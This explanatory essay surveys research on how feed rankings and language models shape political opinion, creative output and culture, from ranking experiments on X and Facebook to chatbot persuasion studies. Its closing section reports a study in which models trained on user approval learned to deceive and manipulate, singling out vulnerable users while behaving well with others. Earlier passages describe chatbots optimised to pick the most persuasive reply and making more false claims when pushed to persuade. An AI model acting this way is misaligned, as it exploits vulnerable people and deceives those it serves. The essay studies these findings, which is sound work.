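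The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could not change feeds on phones, because its browser extension worked only on computers. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, told their participants to use X only in a browser. If someone in the Challenge did a quarter of their scrolling on a computer, the new ranker affected only that quarter. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, it could be four times as large with the ranker on all their devices.

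How well a few weeks of results can stand in for years depends on how quickly the effects fade. If a feed added half a degree of hostility each week, far more would build up over several years if only 2% of the accumulated hostility faded every week than if a quarter did.

| Time on the feed | 25% fades each week | 2% fades each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 10 weeks | 1.9 degrees | 4.6 degrees |
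| Eventually | 2 degrees | 25 degrees |

A one-week experiment couldn't distinguish these cases. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was probably long enough to capture the full effect, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. But political attitudes could take longer to settle than habits of clicking and scrolling.

Volunteers may also differ from other users, especially if they have to install an extension that monitors their feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 16,823 responses to its first survey and 3,739 to its last. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, though they could check only what they had measured.

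### Why the effects may really be small

Comparing a six-month experiment with a week-long one gives no hint that a feed has a large effect that grows with time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees over six months, while Piccardi and colleagues produced a shift of 2.1 degrees in seven days. The comparison is rough because the rankers differed, and so did the amount of scrolling they affected.

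The figures from X point the same way. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held much the same opinions as those who had already been using it. Support for Republican priorities was 42.5% among the new users and 43.3% among the established ones, and negative views of Zelensky were almost identical. If years on the algorithmic feed kept pushing people to the right, the established users should have been well to the right of the new ones. The pattern looks more like an early shift that levels off, though this isn't a proper test because different kinds of people choose the two feeds.

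Small effects also make sense because people spend so little of their day on these posts. Half of the participants in Piccardi's study spent less than about 19 minutes a day on X in their browser, and a tenth of what people saw was hostile political content. That comes to roughly two minutes a day, alongside the influence of conversations, television and everything the person already believes. Position matters a lot in search results because someone choosing between two of them often has no strong reason to prefer either, whereas a committed Republican or Democrat has had years to collect reasons for disliking the other party.

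Even methods designed to reduce partisan hostility don't achieve much more. A meta-analysis cited by Stray and colleagues found an average change of 5.4 degrees, mostly from one-off exercises whose effects may not last.

The average effect could be small even if a few people changed a lot. If one user in a hundred became 50 degrees more hostile and nobody else changed, the average would move by only half a degree, too little for any of these experiments to detect reliably. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups they compared, including Democrats and Republicans. This makes it less likely that opposite effects on the two parties canceled out in the average, but a study of 1,256 people can't rule out a few extreme reactions.

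### How large an effect would matter

Suppose opinions on some question follow a bell curve, with half the population on each side. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the pooled result in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, would put 51.2% of users on one side. A shift of 0.12, the size of the overall effect on X, would put 54.8% there. If 40% of voters use the platform and each votes according to this opinion, that side's lead among all voters would be about 1 point after the smaller shift and nearly 4 points after the larger one.

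Either lead could decide a close election. But the calculation assumes that changes in feelings or policy opinions translate fully into votes, which is unlikely. The X experiment changed views on current events but not party identification.

Effects of this size are also hard to detect. Researchers would need about 27,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The part of the X experiment that tested switching the algorithm on had about 600 in each. Knowing participants' earlier views can reduce the number needed, but a platform could still shift enough votes to decide a close election without an outside experiment detecting it.

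Control requires winning reliably, not just in an occasional close contest. Suppose recessions, scandals and other factors can leave an operator's preferred side anywhere from 10 points behind to 10 points ahead, with every margin equally likely. Adding 1 point to that margin would change the winner in only 5% of contests, the ones the preferred side would otherwise have lost by less than a point. Adding 4 points would change it in 20%, and the operator would need to add at least 10 to win every time.

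If 40% of voters use the platform, changing the lead by 10 points requires a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations among its users. That is nearly three times the overall effect on X and more than ten times the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

A much smaller push would be enough at a tipping point. In the imaginary town where everyone copies the majority of three people, raising a custom's share from 49.8% to 50.3% would eventually spread it to everyone instead of letting it die out, but raising it from 40% to 40.5% would only delay its disappearance. An operator would therefore need to know how close the custom was to the tipping point to make use of a small push.

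A controller must also be able to move people back if it pushes them too far. On X, switching the algorithm off for seven weeks did not undo its effect on opinions, so an operator would need another way to reverse it, such as promoting different accounts.

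## How ranking changes what a culture makes and shares

A feed can change a society even if it doesn't change any reader's mind. If a recommender favours videos shorter than a minute, creators have a reason to make shorter videos. A viewer who loves long documentaries will then find fewer new ones, even if she sorts her feed by date. The experiments on Facebook and X could not detect this kind of change.

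Being able to resist an argument is little help when ranking changes what gets made and shared. Someone who never opens a social media app still reads newspapers whose editors watch what does well on it, and votes for parties whose staff do the same.

### The Music Lab experiment

Hit songs sell many times more than the average song, yet record companies are bad at predicting them. If hits were simply much better than other songs, experts should be able to pick them out. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether listeners create hits by following one another. On a website built for the study, 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

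The website assigned visitors at random. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers could then check whether the same songs out of the 48 became popular in each world, which is impossible outside an experiment because ordinary history happens only once.

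They ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in a random order. The second time, visitors who saw the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. This version is a very simple recommender that ranks by popularity and shows everyone in a world the same list.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets nearly all of them. With four songs, equal shares give 0, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.45. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, so a song with 2% of downloads in one world and 12% in another has a difference of 10 percentage points.

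In both experiments, popularity was spread more unequally among the songs in all eight worlds than in the group that chose without seeing counts. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Inequality and unpredictability were higher in the second experiment, which used the ordered list. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

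The second experiment also listed the most popular songs first, so we can't tell whether listeners copied others or chose the songs that were easiest to find. The setting, 48 songs on a website that people visited once, was very different from a real music market. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and friends also affect what people choose.

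### Small pushes that are hard to aim

In a simple model, a small push can change where a market ends up without producing the intended result. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener downloads a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%.

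If somebody adds one fake download to one of two songs before any listeners arrive, that song's chance of ending up ahead rises from 50% to 75%. If they wait until both songs have 100 downloads, the chance rises only to about 53%. Even the early push fails one time in four, and the favoured song's final share is hard to predict, with a one-in-twenty chance that it ends up with less than 22% of downloads.

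*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the reversed ranking did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered.

A platform can intervene repeatedly, which the experimenters did not do, so cultural markets may be easier to steer than these results suggest. In the two-song model, an operator who sees the favoured song slipping can keep adding fake downloads. Unpredictability is a much bigger problem for someone who intervenes once than for someone who watches the counts and corrects them. The operator would still have to know which song to favour, and downloads are far easier to count than most of what people care about in a culture.

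### From one ranking to the next video

Ranking also changes what people make when they can see how their work performs. Suppose a woman films woodworking lessons for a platform that favours videos that get comments. Her lesson on dovetail joints gets 2,000 views, but her video calling a popular saw a scam gets 40,000 because viewers argue about it. She sees the difference on her statistics page and makes more videos like it. Other woodworkers notice her success and copy her, while a few who dislike arguing stop posting.

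The recommender then retrains on reactions to this new supply, which contains more complaints. A teenager who takes up woodworking that year sees many angry videos about tools and assumes that this is how woodworkers talk. This can happen without anyone persuading him or anyone at the company having an opinion about tools.

Ranking can influence creators who don't know the rule, because they act on what they believe it to be. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes earlier research in which some creators thought that recommenders favoured provocative material and adjusted their work accordingly. Some also believed that toxic comments helped a video spread, which would give them a reason not to delete those comments. Tubefilter (2025), a trade publication for online video, reported creators' complaints that YouTube had begun to favour newer uploads in Shorts, its feed of short videos.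 The claim was unconfirmed, but creators who believe it have a reason to upload more often.

A ranking can also fail to reward things viewers want. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyses a platform that shows each viewer only her favourite category and ignores quality. Every recommendation is relevant, but creators gain nothing from effort, so quality collapses. Showing only content that meets a minimum quality standard restores the incentive.

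*CHASE* (2026) simulates creators who put effort into ranking higher rather than into quality. One language model ranked documents, a second repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality independently. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank highly became a poorer guide to its quality, although the ranking model never changed. The size and pattern of the changes differed a lot between subjects. Human creators have their own reputations and tastes, so they may resist the pressure to write for the ranking more than a rewriting program does.

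### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented real case began in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would help people interact more with friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report drawing on internal documents, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

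Facebook measured "meaningful" interaction in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected.

By the company's own measures, the change worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People found posts from close contacts more meaningful. In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse.

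That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

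Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two of the company's researchers reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from making half its posts negative to making 80% negative, by its own estimate. The team said it did this because of the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. If so, the ranking rule changed the policies offered to all voters, including those without Facebook accounts.

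Most of this evidence comes from people with a reason to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties have an incentive to blame an algorithm for their own nasty campaigns. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the increase. A company spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

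Outrage did not guarantee success either. Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the same half-year. Still, Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India, and parties in such different countries are unlikely to have invented the same excuse. The reports are good evidence that organisations adapted on purpose, but they don't show how much angrier politics became as a result.

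Ranking may also have changed what it means to be someone's friend. In a May 2018 presentation, which Gizmodo published with other internal papers, a Facebook employee argued that ranking gives people little reason to refuse a friend request, because dull posts from acquaintances rarely appear. The employee said that friendship on Facebook then comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday", and that people share fewer personal things with such an audience. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee relied more on argument than on measurement.

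### Learning from likes

Ordinary users adapt too, often without a strategy. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as feelings such as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

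When a user's outraged tweets received twice their usual likes and shares, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Someone who normally posts 40 outraged tweets a month would post about one more if the feedback doubled every day. The estimate accounts for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, and the feedback on their other tweets. Two experiments with 240 people on a simulated Twitter also found that positive feedback increased outrage, which makes it more likely that the feedback is a cause.

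The effect was small, and it was smaller for people who had been tweeting longer. They may have done most of their learning already, much as established users of X's algorithmic feed had probably already followed the accounts it favoured. People also matched the habits of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less influence on whether someone expressed it. If people express outrage because those around them do, taking away the reward may not make them stop.

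Brady and colleagues did not test a ranking algorithm, but ranking matters to their result because it affects how many people see a post, and so how many can like it. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) tested this link in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, which describes a field experiment that showed some Twitter users' posts to more people than usual. The extra exposure increased engagement on average, but users differed greatly in how they responded, so a platform can't assume that more engagement will lead everyone to post more of the same.

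Ranking also affects creators through what they watch. In January 2021, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment on a large video platform whose users both watch and upload (*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*). For eight days, the recommender hid a random 15% of the most popular creators from a tenth of users. Those creators were fewer than one in 2,000 of all who posted, but hiding them cut the average popularity of recommended creators by about a quarter.

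People who no longer saw very popular creators spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos than a control group. Zeng and colleagues think that seeing these creators discourages people from competing with them. Watching less may also have left people more time to film. The extra uploads were no more popular than the users' previous ones, so audiences may not have gained much. But the experiment suggests that a company can lead some of its users to watch more and make less just by recommending what people most like to watch.

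### When a system learns from behaviour it caused

A recommender trains on how people responded to its earlier recommendations, so its data reflect both their tastes and its own influence. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls this feedback loop degenerate if a user's interests drift without limit from where they started.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a version that is easy to calculate. A user's opinion of some topic is a number x from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). The recommender shows items with a stance r, which is 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. After each item, the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

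new x = (1 − α)x + αr

where α is the strength of the item's influence. If α is 0.1, two users who start almost in agreement separate quickly.

| Items shown | Opinion of first user | Opinion of second user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

The gap grows even though this recommender is myopic. An engineer who looked only at the final data would find an enthusiast and an opponent, and might conclude that the recommender's predictions about both had been right from the start.

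Engineers can weaken the loop by sometimes recommending items at random. De Pasquale and colleagues found that this kept opinions away from the extremes but also reduced engagement. It may take a lot of randomness to close most of the gap between the two users. If one item in five has a random stance, the first user's opinion still settles around 0.9 on average and the second's around 0.1.

Better predictions can narrow a user's interests faster. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders in a simulation where clicking on an item made the user more interested in it, and ignoring it made them less interested. The recommenders with exact knowledge of the relevant facts about the user narrowed the user's interests fastest. Two that had to learn by experiment were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. A steady supply of new items can prevent this narrowing, because the system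 then never has to show any one item endlessly. But an "item" in this model can also be a whole category, so a thousand new videos about the same conspiracy theory wouldn't help.

Jiang and colleagues prove that interests move to an extreme and stay there if strong interests keep growing on average and certain other conditions hold. Boredom breaks the first condition. For example, someone who has watched 30 videos about sourdough may not want to watch any more.

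The loop can also drive away creators. In another example from De Pasquale and colleagues, 200 users prefer a popular creator and ten prefer a niche one. Showing everybody their favourite gives the niche creator less than 5% of the exposure, and in the model a creator who gets much less than 10% nearly always quits. The ten fans are then left with the popular creator, whose work they value at 0.2, compared with 0.9 for the niche creator's, even though the recommender predicted everyone's preferences perfectly. These deliberately simple simulations show that such loops can occur, but not how often they do.

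### Whether people's choices become narrower

Three people might each listen to two kinds of music, with no overlap, so the group listens to six. If a recommender then leads all three to listen to the same four kinds instead, each person listens to twice as many kinds as before, but the group listens to two fewer. Researchers would therefore find more diversity if they measured each person separately and less if they measured the group as a whole.

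*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of a music service, which found that people who got recommendations bought more and became more similar to one another in the variety of what they bought. The similarity isn't obviously a loss, since people who have more music in common have more to talk about. But it could hurt musicians whose work falls outside the shared selection.

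According to Jiang and colleagues, a study of the film-rating site MovieLens found that the films the site recommended and the films people engaged with both became less diverse over time. But people may also settle into habits without recommendations, so the trend alone doesn't show how much the recommendations contributed.

Studies of online news have produced conflicting findings. Jiang and colleagues cite one study that linked online services to wider political divisions between users, but also to more exposure to the side they liked less. Several others found evidence against echo chambers in online news. On Facebook, people's own choices limited the political views they saw more than the algorithm did.

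YouTube's recommendations seem to lead viewers away from some kinds of news and politics. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports on researchers who followed recommendations from more than 2,100 videos on politically charged topics. The recommendations tended to drift towards ordinary entertainment. This is the opposite of a political echo chamber, but it also makes a political video less likely to lead viewers to another one.

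*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examined YouTube's recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign, using data from accounts with no viewing history, so past clicks can't explain its findings. Visibility moved from traditional news organisations to politicians and creators who made videos for YouTube. Television material kept more of its visibility than other traditional news, probably because it already suited the format. This pattern gives newspapers a reason to become more like television or YouTubers.

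Better evidence would require records, over many rounds, of what a platform recommended, how people reacted, and how the platform retrained its recommender on those reactions. Pedreschi and colleagues point out that existing data usually leave out the earlier recommendations and the retraining. Without those records, researchers can see whether tastes have narrowed or widened but can't tell how much of the change came from this feedback loop.

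### Whether anything holds culture to a target

A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl. The speaker plays a faint sound, the microphone picks it up, and the amplifier makes it louder each time around the loop. Unlike a thermostat, this feedback loop has no setting to return to, so the sound grows until the equipment can't go any louder.

Most of the evidence on creators and rankings looks like self-reinforcing feedback. A slight advantage for angry posts leads to more angry posts, and nothing brings their share back to a chosen level. Most of the outcomes also surprised the people in charge. Facebook's own researchers told Mark Zuckerberg that a ranking change he had meant to bring friends closer was producing more outrage.

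Engagement was something close to a target for Facebook. When staff saw comments falling, they changed the ranking and checked whether the decline slowed. They could also detect divisive content, and in April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020 the company made a related change for political and health information. When staff suggested extending that change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension if it significantly reduced the points for meaningful interaction. Facebook did not say until August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

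This was a kind of control loop in which people detected the problems and made the corrections, but the first correction took more than two years, long enough for a party to fight a whole election campaign in the new style. The company also corrected the tone of politics only as far as it could while keeping engagement acceptable, so the content of the culture was at most a secondary goal.

A much tighter loop is possible. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a controller that gives a group of items a fixed share of attention by raising their scores whenever they fall behind:

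new score = relevance + γ × shortfall

where γ sets how strongly the controller reacts. If a music service wants folk songs to get 10% of a week's exposure, they should have collected half of that, or 5%, by the middle of the week. If they have only 3%, the shortfall is 0.02, and with γ at 10 every folk song gains 0.2 points. The boost disappears once folk music catches up.

This controller regulates exposure as a thermostat regulates temperature. It could give an operator real control over how often people come across folk music, and musicians who noticed might start to write more of it. It would not control whether listeners come to love folk music, because it measures only what it has shown them. Controlling taste would take a good model of how listeners respond, and De Pasquale and colleagues say that validated models of this kind are scarce. They add that recommenders rely on far less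 dependable models than engineers have in traditional areas of control.

The easiest parts of a culture to control are therefore probably those a platform can count, such as video length, posting frequency and format. A company that wants longer videos can reward watch time, check the average video length a month later, and adjust the reward. It doesn't need a theory of human nature, because creators will work out how to earn the reward. Sincerity, trust and political tolerance are much harder to steer this way because the app doesn't measure them.

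Creators can also reduce their dependence on a platform that puts too much pressure on them. *Threat of Falling Revenues Drives YouTubers towards Patreon*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports that many YouTubers responded to changes in advertising and moderation by also joining Patreon, where fans pay them directly. Some of the audience moved as well, and toxicity increased. YouTube had no control over what those creators published for paying subscribers on Patreon.

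## Language models as advisers and authors

A recommender can only choose among things somebody has already made. If nobody has filmed a clear explanation of a pension reform, the recommender can't show one to anyone. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write one on the spot for a single reader and then answer her questions about it.

### What a chatbot can sense and do

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may mention what she earns, what her husband thinks and what she is afraid of. If the advice doesn't convince her, she will often explain why. A recommendation feed would have to infer all this from the videos she watched. Neither system observes what she does afterwards unless she reports it.

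| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Clicks, pauses, likes and follows | Questions, reasons and objections in the user's own words |
| How it acts | Selects and orders existing items | Writes answers, advice and drafts |
| Range of responses | The items in its catalogue | Any text the model can produce |
| Who starts | The app, once the user opens it | Usually the user |

A language model can produce an enormous range of replies. With only ten plausible choices for each word, there are a billion different nine-word sequences, and real replies often run to hundreds of words. The effective variety is smaller, because a model tends to give similar answers to similar questions and its developers train it to avoid some replies. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, describes one way to exploit this variety, in which the system drafts many replies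 and sends the most persuasive. A chatbot can also continue a conversation without tiring.

A feed's main advantage is that it shows people content without being asked, and chatbots are starting to do the same. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced agents called dots. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), a dot is always on and flags changes in a user's connected email and calendar without being prompted.

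OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. This is OpenAI's own figure, and it counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT all day. OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

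### Chatbots that argue about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the persuasion experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

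A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's own moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. In these experiments the same approach worked on nearly everyone, so a chatbot's ability to choose a different argument for each listener mattered less than people often fear.

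Hackenburg and colleagues also built something close to a control loop for opinions. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. The big commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

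The most persuasive settings also produced more falsehoods. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use lots of facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the source of the persuasion.

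Another team, led by Hause Lin, tried to change how people felt about candidates in real elections. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, and that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later.

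*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor letting the reader interact with the model was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The result on tailoring is consistent with the British study, but that study found that conversation was more persuasive. The British study deserves more weight because it was unusually large and found this advantage for each of two models, though Argyle and colleagues tested controversial issues in the United States, where opinions may be harder to move.

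*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. The model persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A company that openly used its chatbot to promote one party might therefore make the chatbot less persuasive.

### A contest with expert persuaders

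Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people chatted by text with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included former world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

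| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced the best human result, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

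The AI seems to have won because it wrote so much. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, whereas a debater averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

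In the last experiment, people had a conversation and could then give some of a £1 bonus, a small but real sum, to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

### What happens months later, and outside an experiment

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, in most cases about ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

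The remaining 1.9 points are more than would be left if the effect had faded at a steady rate. If 60% of it disappeared every month, as the follow-up in the 2025 study might suggest, only about 1% would be left after five months. About 14% remained after five to ten months. Part of the change may therefore be lasting, though the two studies used different models and the true remaining effect could be as small as 0.4 points.

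The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would choose to argue with a chatbot for that long about a subject like planning law. If one voter in fifty had such a conversation, average opinion in the electorate would shift by about 0.25 points at first, with about 0.04 points remaining months later. Opponents could also use chatbots, and voters would hear from friends and newspapers in the meantime.

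But daily use could have more effect than an experiment. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic often have no opinion to defend, and they may come back many times. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. If each conversation on a subject shifted opinion by a lasting 2 points and the effects added up, five conversations would shift it by 10. The total might be much smaller, because the second conversation will repeat many arguments from the first. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as an open question.

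Records of real conversations cannot easily show whether chatbots change their users' views. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying AI use over long periods, notes that such records are more realistic than experiments but are not designed to identify causes. If someone's questions to a chatbot become more conservative over a year, the chatbot may have changed her mind, or she may have started listening to a different radio station. A better test would randomly assign regular users to slightly different versions of the same assistant for several months, but only the companies that make the assistants could easily run it.

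### Borrowed words, opinions and ideas

A language model can also influence a culture without arguing for anything, because people pick up what it writes. The clearest evidence is about vocabulary. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in speech after its release in late 2022.

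Some of those speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help rather than using the words in their own speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), by Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek, therefore examined unscripted podcast conversations. It found a moderate rise in the use of words associated with AI, but no consistent change in the use of their synonyms. It left open whether AI had caused the rise, since some of the words may have been becoming more common anyway.

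Writing tools can also affect what people think, which matters more than whether they say "delve" more often. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favour one side. These people wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it.

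Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people on other social issues. The assistant changed opinions more than similar suggestions presented as ordinary text, so reading the arguments did not explain the whole effect. Most people did not notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them did not reduce the effect. A suggested sentence ending is easier to accept without thinking than a chatbot's argument for a candidate, which the user can recognize and dispute. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasted.

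Writing tools may also make people's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, especially when the writer was otherwise not very creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another, which gave readers a narrower choice.

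This narrowing can favour one culture's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha gave AI writing suggestions to people in India and the United States. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards American ways of writing. The study was small, with 118 participants, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A model suggests the words its training makes most likely, and accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing something else.

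*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025), by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, reports the opposite effect. More than 800 people from over 40 countries read example ideas and then came up with their own, which the researchers showed to later participants. For some people, the examples included ideas from ChatGPT. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative.

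One likely reason for the difference is that the AI ideas in this experiment added something new to a pool of human ones, whereas the story writers who used AI all got their suggestions from the same source. If so, the effect on a culture depends on how many sources people draw on. An occasional suggestion from a model could widen the range of ideas in an office where everyone has worked together for years. But if every pupil in a school consulted the same chatbot before writing, their essays would probably become more alike.

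None of these studies found a mechanism that pushes people back toward a chosen style when they depart from it. People could pick up "delve" without anyone at OpenAI intending it. But an operator with a preference could promote it through the sentences its assistant suggests, and the experiments with biased assistants suggest that many users would not notice.

### Training on users' approval

Developers often train chatbots on ratings from paid reviewers. They can also train them on feedback from users, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button beneath a reply. Like some recommenders, a chatbot trained on user feedback has an incentive to change users instead of serving them, because its replies can earn users' approval by flattering or misleading them.

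In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models with simulated users who rewarded replies they liked. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

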